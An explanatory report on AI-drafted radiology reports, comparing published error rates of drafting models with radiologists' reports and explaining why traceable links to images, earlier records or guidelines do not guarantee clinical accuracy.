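# Radiologist validation of AI-drafted diagnostic reports, and why traceability does not guarantee clinical accuracy

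## What is an AI-drafted radiology report, and what does signing it mean?

In a radiology report, a radiologist, a physician who specialises in medical imaging, describes what a scan shows and what that probably means for the patient. Radiologists have long dictated these reports, but AI systems can now write a first draft, which a radiologist checks, changes where necessary and signs. Many drafts include ways to trace statements to their sources, such as a highlighted area of the image, a link to an earlier report or a log of the software behind each sentence. A traceable statement can still be wrong about the patient.

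### The report and the signature

Most reports follow roughly the same order. The format in the American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025 revision) starts with the patient's details and relevant clinical information, including any question the referring doctor wants answered. In the body, the radiologist names the examination, compares it with earlier ones, describes the findings and mentions anything that limited the study. The impression comes last and gives the radiologist's conclusion, which is a specific diagnosis if possible or a list of candidates if not, along with any further tests that would help. For example, the findings might include "There is a 9 mm nodule in the right upper lobe" (a small rounded spot in the lung, usually harmless but occasionally an early cancer), and the radiologist might use the impression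 to recommend another scan in three months.

Negative statements matter as much as positive ones, because they are also claims about the patient and can be false. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *CAR Standard for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2010) calls for a direct answer to the clinical question, such as "there is no evidence of a fracture", and advises against blanket disclaimers.

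The referring doctor chooses a treatment based on the report, often without opening the images, and another radiologist may compare next year's scan with it. According to Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026), patients now view nearly half of radiology reports before the ordering doctor does. For those reports, the signing radiologist is the last clinician to read the text before the patient sees it.

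When a treating doctor can't wait for the full report, a radiologist may give a preliminary one, which covers what matters for immediate care and may be incomplete. The American College of Radiology wants departments to label and archive preliminary reports, because somebody may have acted on them. The final report is the definitive record. The radiologist proofreads and signs it, nowadays electronically, and tells the treating doctor if it differs in an important way from the preliminary version. Signing closes the text, so a radiologist who later discovers a mistake normally attaches an addendum, a dated correction that leaves the original wording in place, and contacts the treating doctor directly if the mistake could harm the patient.

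Companies often call AI drafts "preliminary" too, but a preliminary report in the College's sense already contains a physician's interpretation, and colleagues may act on it. An AI draft does not have that standing until a radiologist has validated it, that is, checked it against the images and the patient's record.

Older rules for signing radiology reports are based on the assumption that the signer also looked at the scan and chose the words. The Canadian Association of Radiologists allows proxy signing only by another radiologist, and only when the one who dictated the report is unavailable. It also asks departments to have ways of catching speech recognition errors. Those are comparatively easy to correct because the radiologist knows what she meant to say and can compare it with the text. With an AI draft, there may be no intended sentence to compare the text with. Proofreading will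 catch a missing word, but it won't reveal a tumour the draft left out. The signer is adopting the AI's account of the scan, so the signature is only about as reliable as the check that came before it. This is why automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion with too little checking, is a concern.

### Text-based and image-based drafts

How much checking a draft needs depends on where the AI enters the process. In a text-based draft, the radiologist looks at the scan and states the findings, then the software summarises them, usually as an impression. In an image-based draft, the software interprets the scan and writes the findings.

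Drafting from images is newer than drafting from a radiologist's findings. Software has marked suspicious spots for years, but it left the writing to the radiologist. The newer systems process the entire image and draft many of the findings at once (Palmer, 2026, *FDA gives generative AI in radiology two breakthrough designation nods*). The two kinds of draft also differ in law. AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* describes some room under the FDA's updated guidance for software that summarises a radiologist's findings, while software that analyses images directly is still regulated as a medical device.

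If a text-based draft moves a 9 mm nodule from the right upper lobe to the left, the radiologist can catch the error by comparing the impression with her own findings a few lines above. But if an image-based draft reports a nodule that doesn't exist, or leaves out one that does, she has to go back to the scan because she can't find the error from the text alone.

The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. In June 2026, RadNet's subsidiary DeepHealth launched Reporting Pro, which combines speech recognition, findings and measurements from clinical AI, and AI-generated impressions, according to Imaging Technology News' *DeepHealth Launches Reporting Pro to Automate Radiology Report Writing* (2026). If software produced some of the findings used in an impression and the radiologist accepted them without checking, the impression rests partly on software's interpretation of the scan, even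 though the step that wrote it processed only text.

In its rule for technologists and other non-physicians, the American College of Radiology defines an interpretation by its content and the intellectual activity behind it. A text that meets this definition counts as an interpretation even if only the radiologist will ever see it. The passage does not mention software, but the same reasoning seems to apply to AI drafts based on the images. If so, such a draft is already an interpretation of the scan when the radiologist opens it to review it.

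### From scan to sentence

Most image-based drafting relies on a vision-language model, a system that takes in images and text and produces text. Designs vary and companies publish few details, but the usual process runs like this:

1. The software cuts the scan into small patches, and a component called an image encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers that captures features such as edges, brightness and texture.
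2. A second component converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for words.
3. The language model receives the converted image together with an instruction and any other context. For Harrison.ai's system that context includes earlier images, the clinical history and prior reports, according to the company's announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).
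4. The model calculates a probability for every word (strictly, every word fragment) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the report is complete.

In symbols, with *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on for the successive words, the probability of a whole report is

P(report | image, context) = P(*w*₁ | image, context) × P(*w*₂ | *w*₁, image, context) × P(*w*₃ | *w*₁, *w*₂, image, context) × …

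Developers train the model on a very large number of scans paired with the reports radiologists wrote about them, adjusting it to make the radiologists' words more probable.

Every factor in that product depends on the image and the words so far, and the words alone can largely determine what comes next. After "There is a 9 mm nodule in the right upper", the next word will be "lobe" almost regardless of what the scan shows. Only the image can settle whether the earlier word should have been "right" or "left". Yet basic training scores both predictions in the same way, one word at a time, so the penalty for naming the wrong side is about the same as for an unusual turn of phrase. (Developers can add further training that penalises clinical errors more heavily.) Fluency comes mainly from the language half of the system, which can produce a smooth, conventional report from a poor image or even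 a blank one. The model's prose is much the same whether or not the nodule is there, whereas a human colleague's hesitant writing may reveal doubt about the finding.

Radiologists routinely write phrases like "compared with the previous examination", so a model learns to write them too, and may do so for a patient who has never had a scan before. Eun Kyoung (Amy) Hong, a thoracic radiologist at Stanford, gives this example of a hallucination in *AI and Chest X-Rays*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, and estimates that hallucinations or unsupported statements appear in 15–20% of generated reports. Hong defines a hallucination as a mention of something that was not in the model's input, but this report uses the term for any statement that the images and the record do not support. The opposite error is an omission, a finding that is present in the images but missing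 from the draft.

### What the trail can refer to

People use several terms for the record of how a draft was produced, and the terms are easy to confuse. We can use the same example sentence: "There is a 9 mm nodule in the right upper lobe."

A sentence in the report has *traceability* if someone can follow it back to the inputs, sources and processing steps that produced it, such as a CT series, an earlier report and a specific model version. *Provenance* is the record of where the information came from and who or what changed it. It might show that the software wrote "8 mm" at 10:02 and a radiologist changed it to "9 mm" at 10:06.

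*Explainability* is the software's ability to give reasons for its output, such as a heatmap that colours the parts of the image that supposedly counted most, or a written rationale like "rounded opacity with sharp margins". *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the stated source or reason actually produced the sentence. A reason can be easy to understand and still have had nothing to do with the output. One rough test of a heatmap is to blank out the highlighted area and run the model again. If the sentence about the nodule doesn't change, the heatmap was probably unfaithful.

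*Clinical accuracy* is agreement with the patient's actual condition, with nothing important added or left out. If a draft reports a nodule of about 9 mm in a particular lobe, the nodule must exist, its location and approximate size must be right, and there must not be a second nodule that the draft omits. Doing well on the other four terms doesn't establish any of this. For example, a rib and a blood vessel that overlap on an X-ray can look like a nodule. A perfectly faithful heatmap will show that the model reacted to that spot, even though the patient has no nodule.

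### Measuring whether a draft is right

For a single finding, researchers usually report two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the finding whose drafts report it. Specificity is the share of patients without the finding whose drafts correctly leave it out. If 50 of 1,000 chest X-rays show a nodule and the drafts mention it in 45 of those 50, sensitivity is 90%. If the drafts leave it out in 855 of the other 950, specificity is also 90%. But the remaining 95 drafts report a nodule that isn't there, so only 45 of the 140 drafts that report a nodule are right, or about a third.

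The problem is worse for whole reports. Sham Sokka of DeepHealth told Palmer that developers have mostly validated AI tools on sensitivity for an individual finding, whereas a drafting system, which may identify thousands of findings, also has to be highly specific. For example, if a system checks for 100 findings that the patient doesn't have, with 99% specificity on each, the chance of at least one false statement is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63% (assuming the errors are independent, which they won't quite be). Hong, who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer that they are also generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely. In the example sentence, "9 mm" and "right upper lobe" would therefore be in doubt even if "nodule" is correct.

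Researchers who want to grade a report as a whole often borrow RADPEER, a peer-review scale for radiologists. The American College of Radiology's *Radpeer Data Dictionary* defines five scores:

| Score | Meaning | Likely to matter clinically? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer agrees with the interpretation | – |
| 2a | Discrepancy, but an understandable miss | No |
| 2b | Discrepancy, but an understandable miss | Yes |
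| 3a | Discrepancy on something a radiologist should get right most of the time | No |
| 3b | Discrepancy on something a radiologist should get right most of the time | Yes |

The American College of Radiology's *RADPEER* page explains that, in the program's original use, radiologists review earlier work as part of their routine reading. When reading a new scan, a radiologist looks at earlier images of the same area, forms an opinion of the earlier interpretation and scores it. RADPEER therefore records agreement between readers, so if both miss a nodule, the earlier interpretation still gets a 1, the score for agreement.

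Studies of AI drafts have adapted the scale. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* counts the share of drafts that score 3b and, as a stricter test, the share that score either 2b or 3b. The direction of scoring differs between studies, so readers should check it. *Disease probability-enhanced follow-up chest X-ray radiology report summary generation* uses a five-point scale, also called RADPEER, on which 5 means complete agreement and 1 is the worst score.

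### Where the products stand in late 2026

Three companies have announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has granted a "breakthrough" designation to their image-based drafting software.

Cognita CXR, which drafts text from chest X-rays, was the first to receive the FDA's breakthrough device designation, in March 2026. Its developer belongs to Mosaic Clinical Technologies, a subsidiary of the large practice Radiology Partners. Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*, cites the company's preliminary internal figures, which show an 18% gain in reading efficiency and improvements of 16% to 65% in the detection of various findings. Aidoc's First Read, which also drafts text from chest X-rays, followed in June. According to Palmer, its designation covers the detection and description of four life-threatening findings,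 a narrower scope than headlines suggested.

Harrison.ai announced the third in late November. The company reports that showing radiologists a draft cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study, and that in internal tests on 14 kinds of finding, the drafts contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. The second figure is encouraging, but it measures only what the drafts would add, not how often they report something that isn't there.

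None of the three designations permits a company to sell its device. The FDA's *Breakthrough Devices Program* page describes a voluntary scheme for devices that offer more effective treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. A company can apply at any time before it submits the device for marketing. Designation gives the company more contact with the agency's experts and priority review, but the device must still meet the usual standards of safety and effectiveness. By the end of 2025 the agency had granted 1,246 designations but had authorised only 185 of the devices for marketing, about 15%. Some of the others were designated recently and may still be authorised, so 15% is not a success rate.

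In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of which uses generative AI. In November Harrison.ai still described its own drafting software as investigational, neither cleared nor approved. Such systems are nevertheless processing patients' scans. Palmer found them in use at Radiology Partners practices and among Aidoc's customers, in research studies that ethics boards had approved. Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut was about to try First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units.

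## How often are AI drafts wrong, and in what ways?

On chest X-rays, the best image-based drafts come close to radiologists' own reports in accuracy, and in one study a commercial model did better. Many other models do much worse, and drafts of CT reports are even less reliable. Error rates depend heavily on the model, the patients and who counts the errors.

### A close comparison at the Mayo Clinic

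Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting*, describe MAIRA-X, a drafting system that Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic trained on about 2.4 million chest X-ray studies. They tested it on 600 other studies. Half matched the mix of patients seen in practice. For the other half, they chose only studies that showed at least one line or tube, such as a catheter or a breathing tube, because doctors often order chest X-rays to check that these devices are in the right place.

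Nine radiologists took part, with three reviewing each study. They read the original report and the MAIRA-X draft without knowing which was which, correcting content errors and ignoring style. An error counted as critical if it could affect the patient's care or called for a message to the treating doctor. The researchers excluded 39 studies with missing or invalid reviews, leaving 561.

| | MAIRA-X drafts | Radiologists' reports |
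|---|---|---|
| Sentences without an error | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| Reports with a critical error | 4.6% | 3.0% |
| Reports with at least one omission | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| Reports with at least one wrong sentence | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Reports that needed no change | 79.3% | 84.6% |

MAIRA-X gets 2.6% of its sentences wrong and the radiologists get 2.3% wrong, so their error rates per sentence are almost identical. But a doctor acts on the whole report, and the chance of an error grows with each sentence, just as it does with each finding. If we again assume that errors are independent, a five-sentence report has a 12.3% chance (1 − 0.974⁵) of containing an error when MAIRA-X writes it and an 11.0% chance when a radiologist does. These figures happen to match exactly the shares of reports in which the reviewers found a wrong sentence. For a ten-sentence MAIRA-X report, the chance would be 23%.

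A score based on the sentences in the draft is also poorly suited to measuring omissions, because it grades only what the draft includes. Apart from critical errors, MAIRA-X fell furthest behind on omissions in relative terms.

The reviewers often disagreed. For more than 80% of the errors, only one of the three had flagged anything. The three most senior radiologists therefore re-examined every case in which anyone had reported a critical error, and settled each by majority. The critical error rates fell to 3.1% for the drafts and 1.2% for the radiologists' reports. Sharma and colleagues reasonably present the 3.1% as a sign of quality, but MAIRA-X's critical error rate rose relative to the radiologists', from about one and a half times theirs before the second review to more than two and a half times after it.

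All the test studies came from one Mayo site, so the results may not apply to other hospitals. MAIRA-X was also weak at recognising misplaced lines and tubes. Only 7.7% of the lines and tubes in the Mayo data were misplaced. A misplaced tube often needs immediate attention, and the researchers advise radiologists to check every reported position against the image.

### Five models in one emergency department

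*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, first released in December 2025, covers a much wider range of quality. The researchers used X-rays from 478 patients who came to a Seoul emergency department with fever or respiratory symptoms and had a chest CT on the same day. Five models each drafted a report from the X-ray alone. Three thoracic radiologists graded these drafts and the original report without knowing who or what wrote them.

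| Source of report | RADPEER 3b (serious, avoidable error) | Acceptable with at most minor revision | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% |
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% |

The worst model's rate of serious errors was eight times the best model's, so an average for "AI drafts" would mean very little. AIRead, the only commercial model of the five, outperformed the radiologists. This may be partly because a national strike by junior doctors left senior radiologists covering emergency shifts on top of their usual work for part of the study period, and because the original reports were terse, with a median of five words. Two of the senior authors own shares in AIRead's maker, Soombit.ai, where one is chief technical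 officer and the other is medical director, although a colleague without ties to the company controlled and analysed the data. MAIRA-2, the predecessor of MAIRA-X, was built to use earlier images and reports as well, so the test probably put it at a disadvantage.

AIRead's hallucination rate of 0.3% counts only information that nobody could get from a single frontal X-ray, such as the patient's history or a comparison with an earlier scan. It excludes ordinary false findings, so it does not show how often the drafts were wrong. Measured against the CT scans, AIRead's drafts reported a lung opacity (a hazy or solid patch, often a sign of infection) in 65 of the 221 patients who had none, compared with 33 for the radiologists' reports. But AIRead also detected more of the real opacities, 78% compared with the radiologists' 61%.

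AIRead's design may explain this combination. According to the supplement to *Comparative evaluation*, one component sorts suspicious regions of the image into 61 categories of finding, and a language model turns the result into a report. This probably makes the report less likely to mention an earlier scan that doesn't exist, but it doesn't prevent errors when the first component misclassifies a normal shadow as an opacity.

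### The wider literature

*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 studies published up to May 2026, mostly in radiology but also in fields such as endoscopy and pathology. The reviewers judged none of the studies to be at low risk of bias. Only five were prospective or took place in real clinical workflows, and only 36 reported any clinically relevant result, such as expert ratings, errors or reporting time. The definitions varied too much for the reviewers to calculate a pooled error rate.

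They also found that the technical studies accounted poorly for failed or unusable drafts. If, for example, a model returns nonsense for 5% of scans and the researchers leave those scans out, the published error rate covers only the other 95%.

*Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model* (Hong, Ham and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest studies in the review, tested a chest X-ray model trained on 8.8 million images and their reports. Four radiologists rated an AI draft and a human report for each of 2,145 X-rays, giving 8,580 ratings per source. They would have accepted 70.5% of the AI drafts without changes, compared with 73.3% of the human reports. According to the review, the rate of missed findings was 18.5% for the drafts and 17.8% for the human reports.

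The false positives need a correction. In its running text, the review prints 1,527 of 8,580 for the AI drafts and calls this 11.3%, but the fraction works out at 17.8%. The number 1,527 is in fact the count of missed findings in the radiologists' reports, so somebody probably copied it into the wrong place. A summary table in the same review gives 971 of 8,580, which does come to 11.3%, against 9.7% for the radiologists. The abstract of the original study confirms the total number of ratings but contains no count of false positives, so the corrected figure rests on the review's table and the arithmetic. (These are also ratings, not patients: four radiologists objecting to the same draft would add four.)

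A later study of several patient groups, described in ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026), had broadly similar results. It rated 88.4% of the AI drafts acceptable, a share similar to that for radiologists' reports, but fewer of the drafts were usable without revision. The drafts caught more of the abnormalities that needed referral but also raised more false alarms. Most of the thoracic radiologists surveyed did not think the drafts were reliable enough to replace human reports.

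Drafting from text is easier than drafting from images, because a radiologist has already interpreted the scan. AuntMinnie's *Should hospitals pursue local domain LLM adaptation for radiology reports?* describes a test with reports from five hospitals. About 81.5% of the drafts from a specialised model, LLM-RadSum, were ready to sign without safety issues, while 74.7% of those from OpenAI's older general model GPT-4o first needed small corrections. These figures show how well a model summarises the stated findings, and even a perfect summary will omit a fracture that the radiologist overlooked.

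### Kinds of error

Researchers classify errors slightly differently, but most errors fall into five groups: added findings, omissions, wrong details, invented comparisons and misplaced certainty.

An added finding is one that the draft reports but the patient doesn't have. In the Seoul study, Lingshu's draft for a 66-year-old woman with a fever mentioned a breathing tube that wasn't there. Every reader had interpreted the X-ray as normal. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model shows promise in chest x-ray study* reproduces a case from the study by Hong and colleagues. The AI draft correctly reported a broken collarbone that the radiologist's report did not mention. It also reported a pneumothorax, air that has leaked around the lung and can make it collapse, which none of the three reference radiologists saw. A radiologist impressed that the draft caught the broken collarbone might well accept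 the pneumothorax too quickly.

Omissions can be just as serious. A 26-year-old man in the Seoul study had chest pain and a large pneumothorax on the right, and Lingshu's draft did not mention it. Its drafts missed all nine pneumothoraxes in the study. Leaving out a negative finding can also matter. If a doctor orders a CT to rule out a blood clot in the lungs, a draft that never mentions clots leaves the main question unanswered.

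Sometimes the draft has the right finding but gets the side, position, size or severity wrong. Size is a particular problem on CT. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with radiologists' reports and found that one leading CT model, NV-Reason-CT, stated only 13 of the 1,852 sizes radiologists had given for findings it also described. Another model, nnFoundationViT, stated most of the sizes but got only 58% of those right. The size of a lung nodule often determines whether the patient needs another scan.

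Invented comparisons were common among the open-source models tested in Seoul. The researchers supplied only one image per patient, but some drafts by Lingshu and MAIRA-2 compared it with an earlier one. Falsely describing a nodule as "unchanged" is dangerous because a nodule that has stayed the same for two years is much less worrying than a new one. One MedVersa draft contained a baseless statement about communication with a physician. If a radiologist signed that draft, someone reading the record could think that an urgent result had been passed on when it hadn't.

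The last group of errors concerns certainty. A draft may state a diagnosis as fact when the scan only makes it possible, for example by turning "may represent pneumonia" into "pneumonia". A draft may also hedge when the scan is clear. When a pneumothorax had plainly compressed part of a patient's lung, MedGemma's draft offered a tumour, infection, fluid and consolidation as explanations. A list that long will often include a correct item, but the referring doctor learns very little from it.

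### Why the count depends on the grader

The error groups overlap. If a draft places a left-sided nodule on the right, one grader may count one error for the wrong side, while another counts two, an omission on the left and an added finding on the right. Graders also need to decide which errors matter.

RadMatch is an attempt to make these decisions visible. A language model splits the draft and a radiologist's reference report into separate findings, then pairs the findings that concern the same thing. If the draft puts a nodule on the wrong side, the two findings stay paired and the mismatch counts as one error. Fixed rules and a language model grade the differences, and every finding gets one of four levels of importance, from "routine" to "critical". Readers can check the total by looking up the pair of findings behind each error.

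To test the method, Corbière and colleagues took reports on 100 chest and abdominal CT scans and had a language model write three altered versions of each, with zero to seven deliberate errors. Two radiologists independently compared each version with the original. Together they logged 1,582 errors, mostly added findings or errors of certainty, but rated only 29% of the total as clinically significant, although the researchers had meant every deliberate error to be significant. The radiologists probably considered many of the added findings too minor to change the patient's care.

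The radiologists did not agree on which errors were significant. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares how two graders rank the same reports, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The radiologists reached 0.69 for the total number of errors but only 0.40 for the number of significant ones. Leaving ties aside, a τ of 0.40 means that for any two reports, the radiologists agreed about 70% of the time on which was worse, compared with 50% by chance. They were comparing one text with another, which is easier than judging a draft against a scan.

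The difference between a "critical error rate" of 4.6% in one study and 18% in another may partly reflect stricter grading in the second. Comparisons within a study are more reliable because the same people grade both kinds of report.

Many added findings may be trivial, but many others are not. Corbière and colleagues also used RadMatch to compare 13 CT models and 10 chest X-ray models with a fixed report that calls every scan normal. Several chest X-ray models did better than this report. On one widely used collection of hospital X-rays, the best model made 2.08 significant errors per report, compared with 2.53 for the fixed report. The CT models made more significant errors than the fixed report in 38 of 41 tests, mainly because they added more unsupported findings than correct ones. One CT model, Merlin, reported a previous hysterectomy in 84% of the studies in one collection, and in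 86% of those in which the radiologist had described a prostate.

Counting errors this way treats the radiologist's report as the truth. The broken collarbone in Hong's study would have counted as an added finding because the radiologist hadn't reported it. This limitation probably doesn't explain away the CT models' poor results, though. On two of the four CT collections, even in the most favourable test, between 43% and 69% of the models' unsupported claims would have to be harmless or correct just for the models to match the fixed report.

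### Why similar wording is a poor test

Reading thousands of drafts is expensive, so developers often use automatic scores. Many of these measure how closely the wording of a draft matches a radiologist's report. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has *L* words and the texts have *m* and *n* words, the usual balanced score is

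2*L* / (*m* + *n*)

Suppose the radiologist wrote the 11-word sentence "There is a 9 mm nodule in the right upper lobe". A draft that says "left" instead of "right" shares ten of those words and scores 20/22, or 91%. "Right upper lobe nodule measuring 9 mm" is correct, but the longest sequence of words it shares with the original is "right upper lobe", so it scores 6/18, or 33%. The draft with the wrong side could lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong lung, yet it scores almost three times as high as the accurate one.

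Newer similarity scores compare meanings and handle paraphrases better, but they still don't reliably separate harmless differences from dangerous ones. Other tools extract the findings and the relations between them. *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* (Alzughaibi, 2026) used one of these, RadGraph, to assess the model RadVLM's drafts of 3,000 chest X-ray reports. The average score was 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, far from a close match. Even this kind of score gives a missed pneumothorax no more weight than a missed trivial finding.

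Good prose can mislead human readers too. In the Seoul study, the graders rated the language of 88% of Lingshu's reports as clear, compared with 78% of the radiologists' reports, even though Lingshu had by far the most serious errors.

The more recent approach, which works much better, has a language model read both reports and count the clinical errors, as RadMatch does. RadMatch's counts of significant errors in the altered CT reports agreed with the radiologists' counts about as well as the radiologists agreed with each other. When three radiologists audited its decisions on 60 studies, they confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted, though they downgraded a quarter of those it had classified as significant.

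However, language models can undercount omissions. Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, inserted one, two or three errors into otherwise correct reports and asked several models to count them. The models found most of the added findings, but all of them undercounted omissions when a report had more than one. A hospital that used such a model to monitor its drafts could therefore underestimate how much they leave out.

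## What does traceability show, and why can a fully traceable report be wrong?

A traceable sentence is easier to check, but its source may be wrong, out of date or about another patient, or the source may not support the sentence. If the draft leaves out a tumour, it has no sentence about the tumour to trace.

Developers can attach four kinds of trace to a draft: a link from a sentence to a region of the image, a link to an earlier report or another entry in the patient's record, a link to a guideline or paper, and a log of what the software and the radiologist did.

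### A link to a region of the image

In grounded report generation, software drafts a report and marks the part of the image that each finding refers to, usually with a box. For example, a draft that mentions a 9 mm nodule in the right upper lobe would come with a box around the nodule.

Models produce these boxes in different ways. MAIRA-2, one of the models in the Seoul comparison, writes a sentence and then generates the coordinates of its box in the same way it generates words. *Generalised Medical Phrase Grounding* (Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson, 2025) describes MedGrounder, which adds boxes to a finished report. It receives the image and one sentence at a time, and returns one box, several or none. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* (Seibold, Jaus and colleagues, 2026) presents CheXTR, which first predicts a list of findings, each with a name, a location among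 187 anatomical regions and attributes such as severity. A template or a small language model then turns the list into prose. The language model also labels each sentence with the entries it came from.

What a link can show depends on whether it was made before or after the text. In CheXTR, the sentence depends on an entry in the list, so the link reflects how the sentence was produced. MedGrounder adds its boxes after the text is complete, so they can't be the reason for a sentence. They show only where a second model would place the finding. A prompt published with *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) similarly instructs a language model to insert boxes into existing reasoning without changing the wording.

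Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson tested both approaches on 915 chest X-rays and got similar results. They used F1 scores, which penalise both missing and wrong statements and have a maximum of 100. When MAIRA-2 wrote the text and the boxes together, it scored 53.9 for agreement with the radiologist's report, 77.6 for placing the boxes for correct sentences, and 27.9 when sentences with boxes had to be right in both respects. When MedGrounder added the boxes afterwards, the scores were 53.7, 75.4 and 28.2. The boxes scored higher than the text in both versions.

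A report can also locate findings accurately but omit most of them. Seibold and colleagues compared six systems on VinDr-CXR, a collection in which radiologists had drawn boxes around every finding from a fixed list. When MAIRA-2 named one of these findings, the region it marked contained the centre of the radiologist's box 86.5% of the time, but it named only 31.2% of the findings. The figures for CheXTR were 96.3% and 38.7%. Multiplying each pair of figures, we find that MAIRA-2 both named and located about 27% of the findings, and CheXTR about 37%. Some of the remaining findings may have been too minor for an ordinary report, but probably not most of them.

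Even a well-placed box may not show that the model examined the individual patient's image. Seibold and colleagues also tested a reference method that was given the correct names of the findings and put a box where each usually appears. On a second collection, MS-CXR, these boxes contained the centre of the radiologist's box 93.6% of the time, compared with 91.0% for MAIRA-2. An enlarged heart is in roughly the same place in every patient, so a box around it is weak evidence that the model examined this patient's heart. On VinDr-CXR, the usual positions were right only 65.0% of the time, so the models' regions did carry information about the individual patient there.

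There isn't always a single correct region either. Researchers usually measure the agreement between two regions *A* and *B* as intersection over union:

IoU = area covered by both *A* and *B* / area covered by *A* or *B*

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical regions and 0 for regions that don't overlap. In *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), 501 radiologists and trainees from 71 countries reasoned aloud about chest X-rays while using the cursor to trace the areas they were considering. The average IoU between pairs of readers was 0.60, the same as for two equal-sized regions that each cover three quarters of the other. A moderate mismatch between the software's box and a radiologist's therefore does not prove an error.

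The same researchers had three other radiologists grade written reasoning about 300 X-rays without knowing who or what had produced it. On a five-point scale for location, the human reasoning scored 4.88, GPT 5.2 scored 3.79 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 3.50. Both models scored lower on abnormal X-rays, where there was a disease to locate (3.42 and 2.96), than on normal ones (4.20 and 4.07).

A box can also be in the right place but have the wrong label. A hazy patch at the bottom of a lung might be pneumonia, fluid or collapsed lung tissue, and the same box fits all three. A box makes little sense for negative statements, because "no pneumothorax" doesn't refer to any one spot. In the collection that Zhang, Chandra and Nicolson used, about 41% of the test sentences had no box for reasons like this, but some older grounding models drew one anyway.

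### A link to an earlier report or record entry

Drafting software can search a patient's record, give the language model the relevant passages and store the date and location of each passage the model uses. If a draft begins "Known 9 mm nodule in the right upper lobe", the radiologist can then open last year's CT report at the source sentence and confirm that somebody wrote this in the record.

Language models are fairly good at transferring statements from one report to another. In *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale*, Puttkammer, Drexel and colleagues (2026) used one to convert free-text reports into structured forms. Five residents checked 920 of the structured reports against the original text, field by field. They found unsupported content in 1.0% of the X-ray reports and 1.5% of the CT reports, and left 88.7% of all fields unchanged. The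 sample excluded reports for which the software had chosen an unsuitable form, so the results for a whole archive would be somewhat worse.

The residents compared text with text, though, so they could not catch anything the original radiologist had overlooked. The forms also mark anything the original report did not cover as "not mentioned". This accurately describes the report, but a later reader or software program could easily take it to mean that the patient didn't have the condition.

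Earlier reports are not very reliable evidence, as the radiologists' own errors in the Seoul study suggest. Sharma, Long and colleagues compared their new readings of X-rays with the hospital's original reports. Where the original report mentioned a pneumothorax, only 55.4% of the new readings did, even though the new readers agreed closely with one another about which X-rays showed one. The original radiologists may have had other images or information, so their reports weren't necessarily wrong. But a link to one of those reports would hardly establish whether the patient had a pneumothorax.

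An earlier report can be correct but out of date. Suppose last year's report gives a nodule's size as 9 mm, and the nodule has since grown to 14 mm. If the AI draft says "unchanged 9 mm nodule", the measurement can be traced to last year's report, but "unchanged" compares two scans and the link leads to only one of them. The patient might miss a biopsy as a result. The earlier report might also belong to someone else because a clerk filed it under the wrong name.

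Copying can also make a mistake look better supported than it is. If one radiologist mistakes a blood vessel for a nodule and the next two reports copy the finding, a draft can cite three reports for a nodule that never existed, even though all three rely on the first radiologist's reading of one scan.

### A link to a guideline or paper

A draft may cite a guideline when it recommends a follow-up scan. To produce such citations, the software usually searches a collection of documents, passes the most relevant sections to the language model and asks it to add a reference after each claim. The reference can lead to a real document that does not contain what the draft attributes to it. Recent measurements of how this technique performs come from medical and biomedical question answering rather than from radiology drafts.

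*OpenBioRQ* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents on unsolved biomedical research questions, audited 4,649 citations that led to real documents. The cited paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%.

A word-for-word quotation should be easier to check than a reference to an entire paper. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes guidelines and told them to back every claim with an exact quotation. Software then looked for each quotation in the source, and another language model judged whether the quotation supported the claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. The best models reached 72–78% for full support.

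Most of the claims without full support were partially supported. For instance, a quotation might recommend the drug in the answer but not the dose. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. Many of the claims were therefore faithful to the guideline, but a doctor couldn't have known this from the original quotations.

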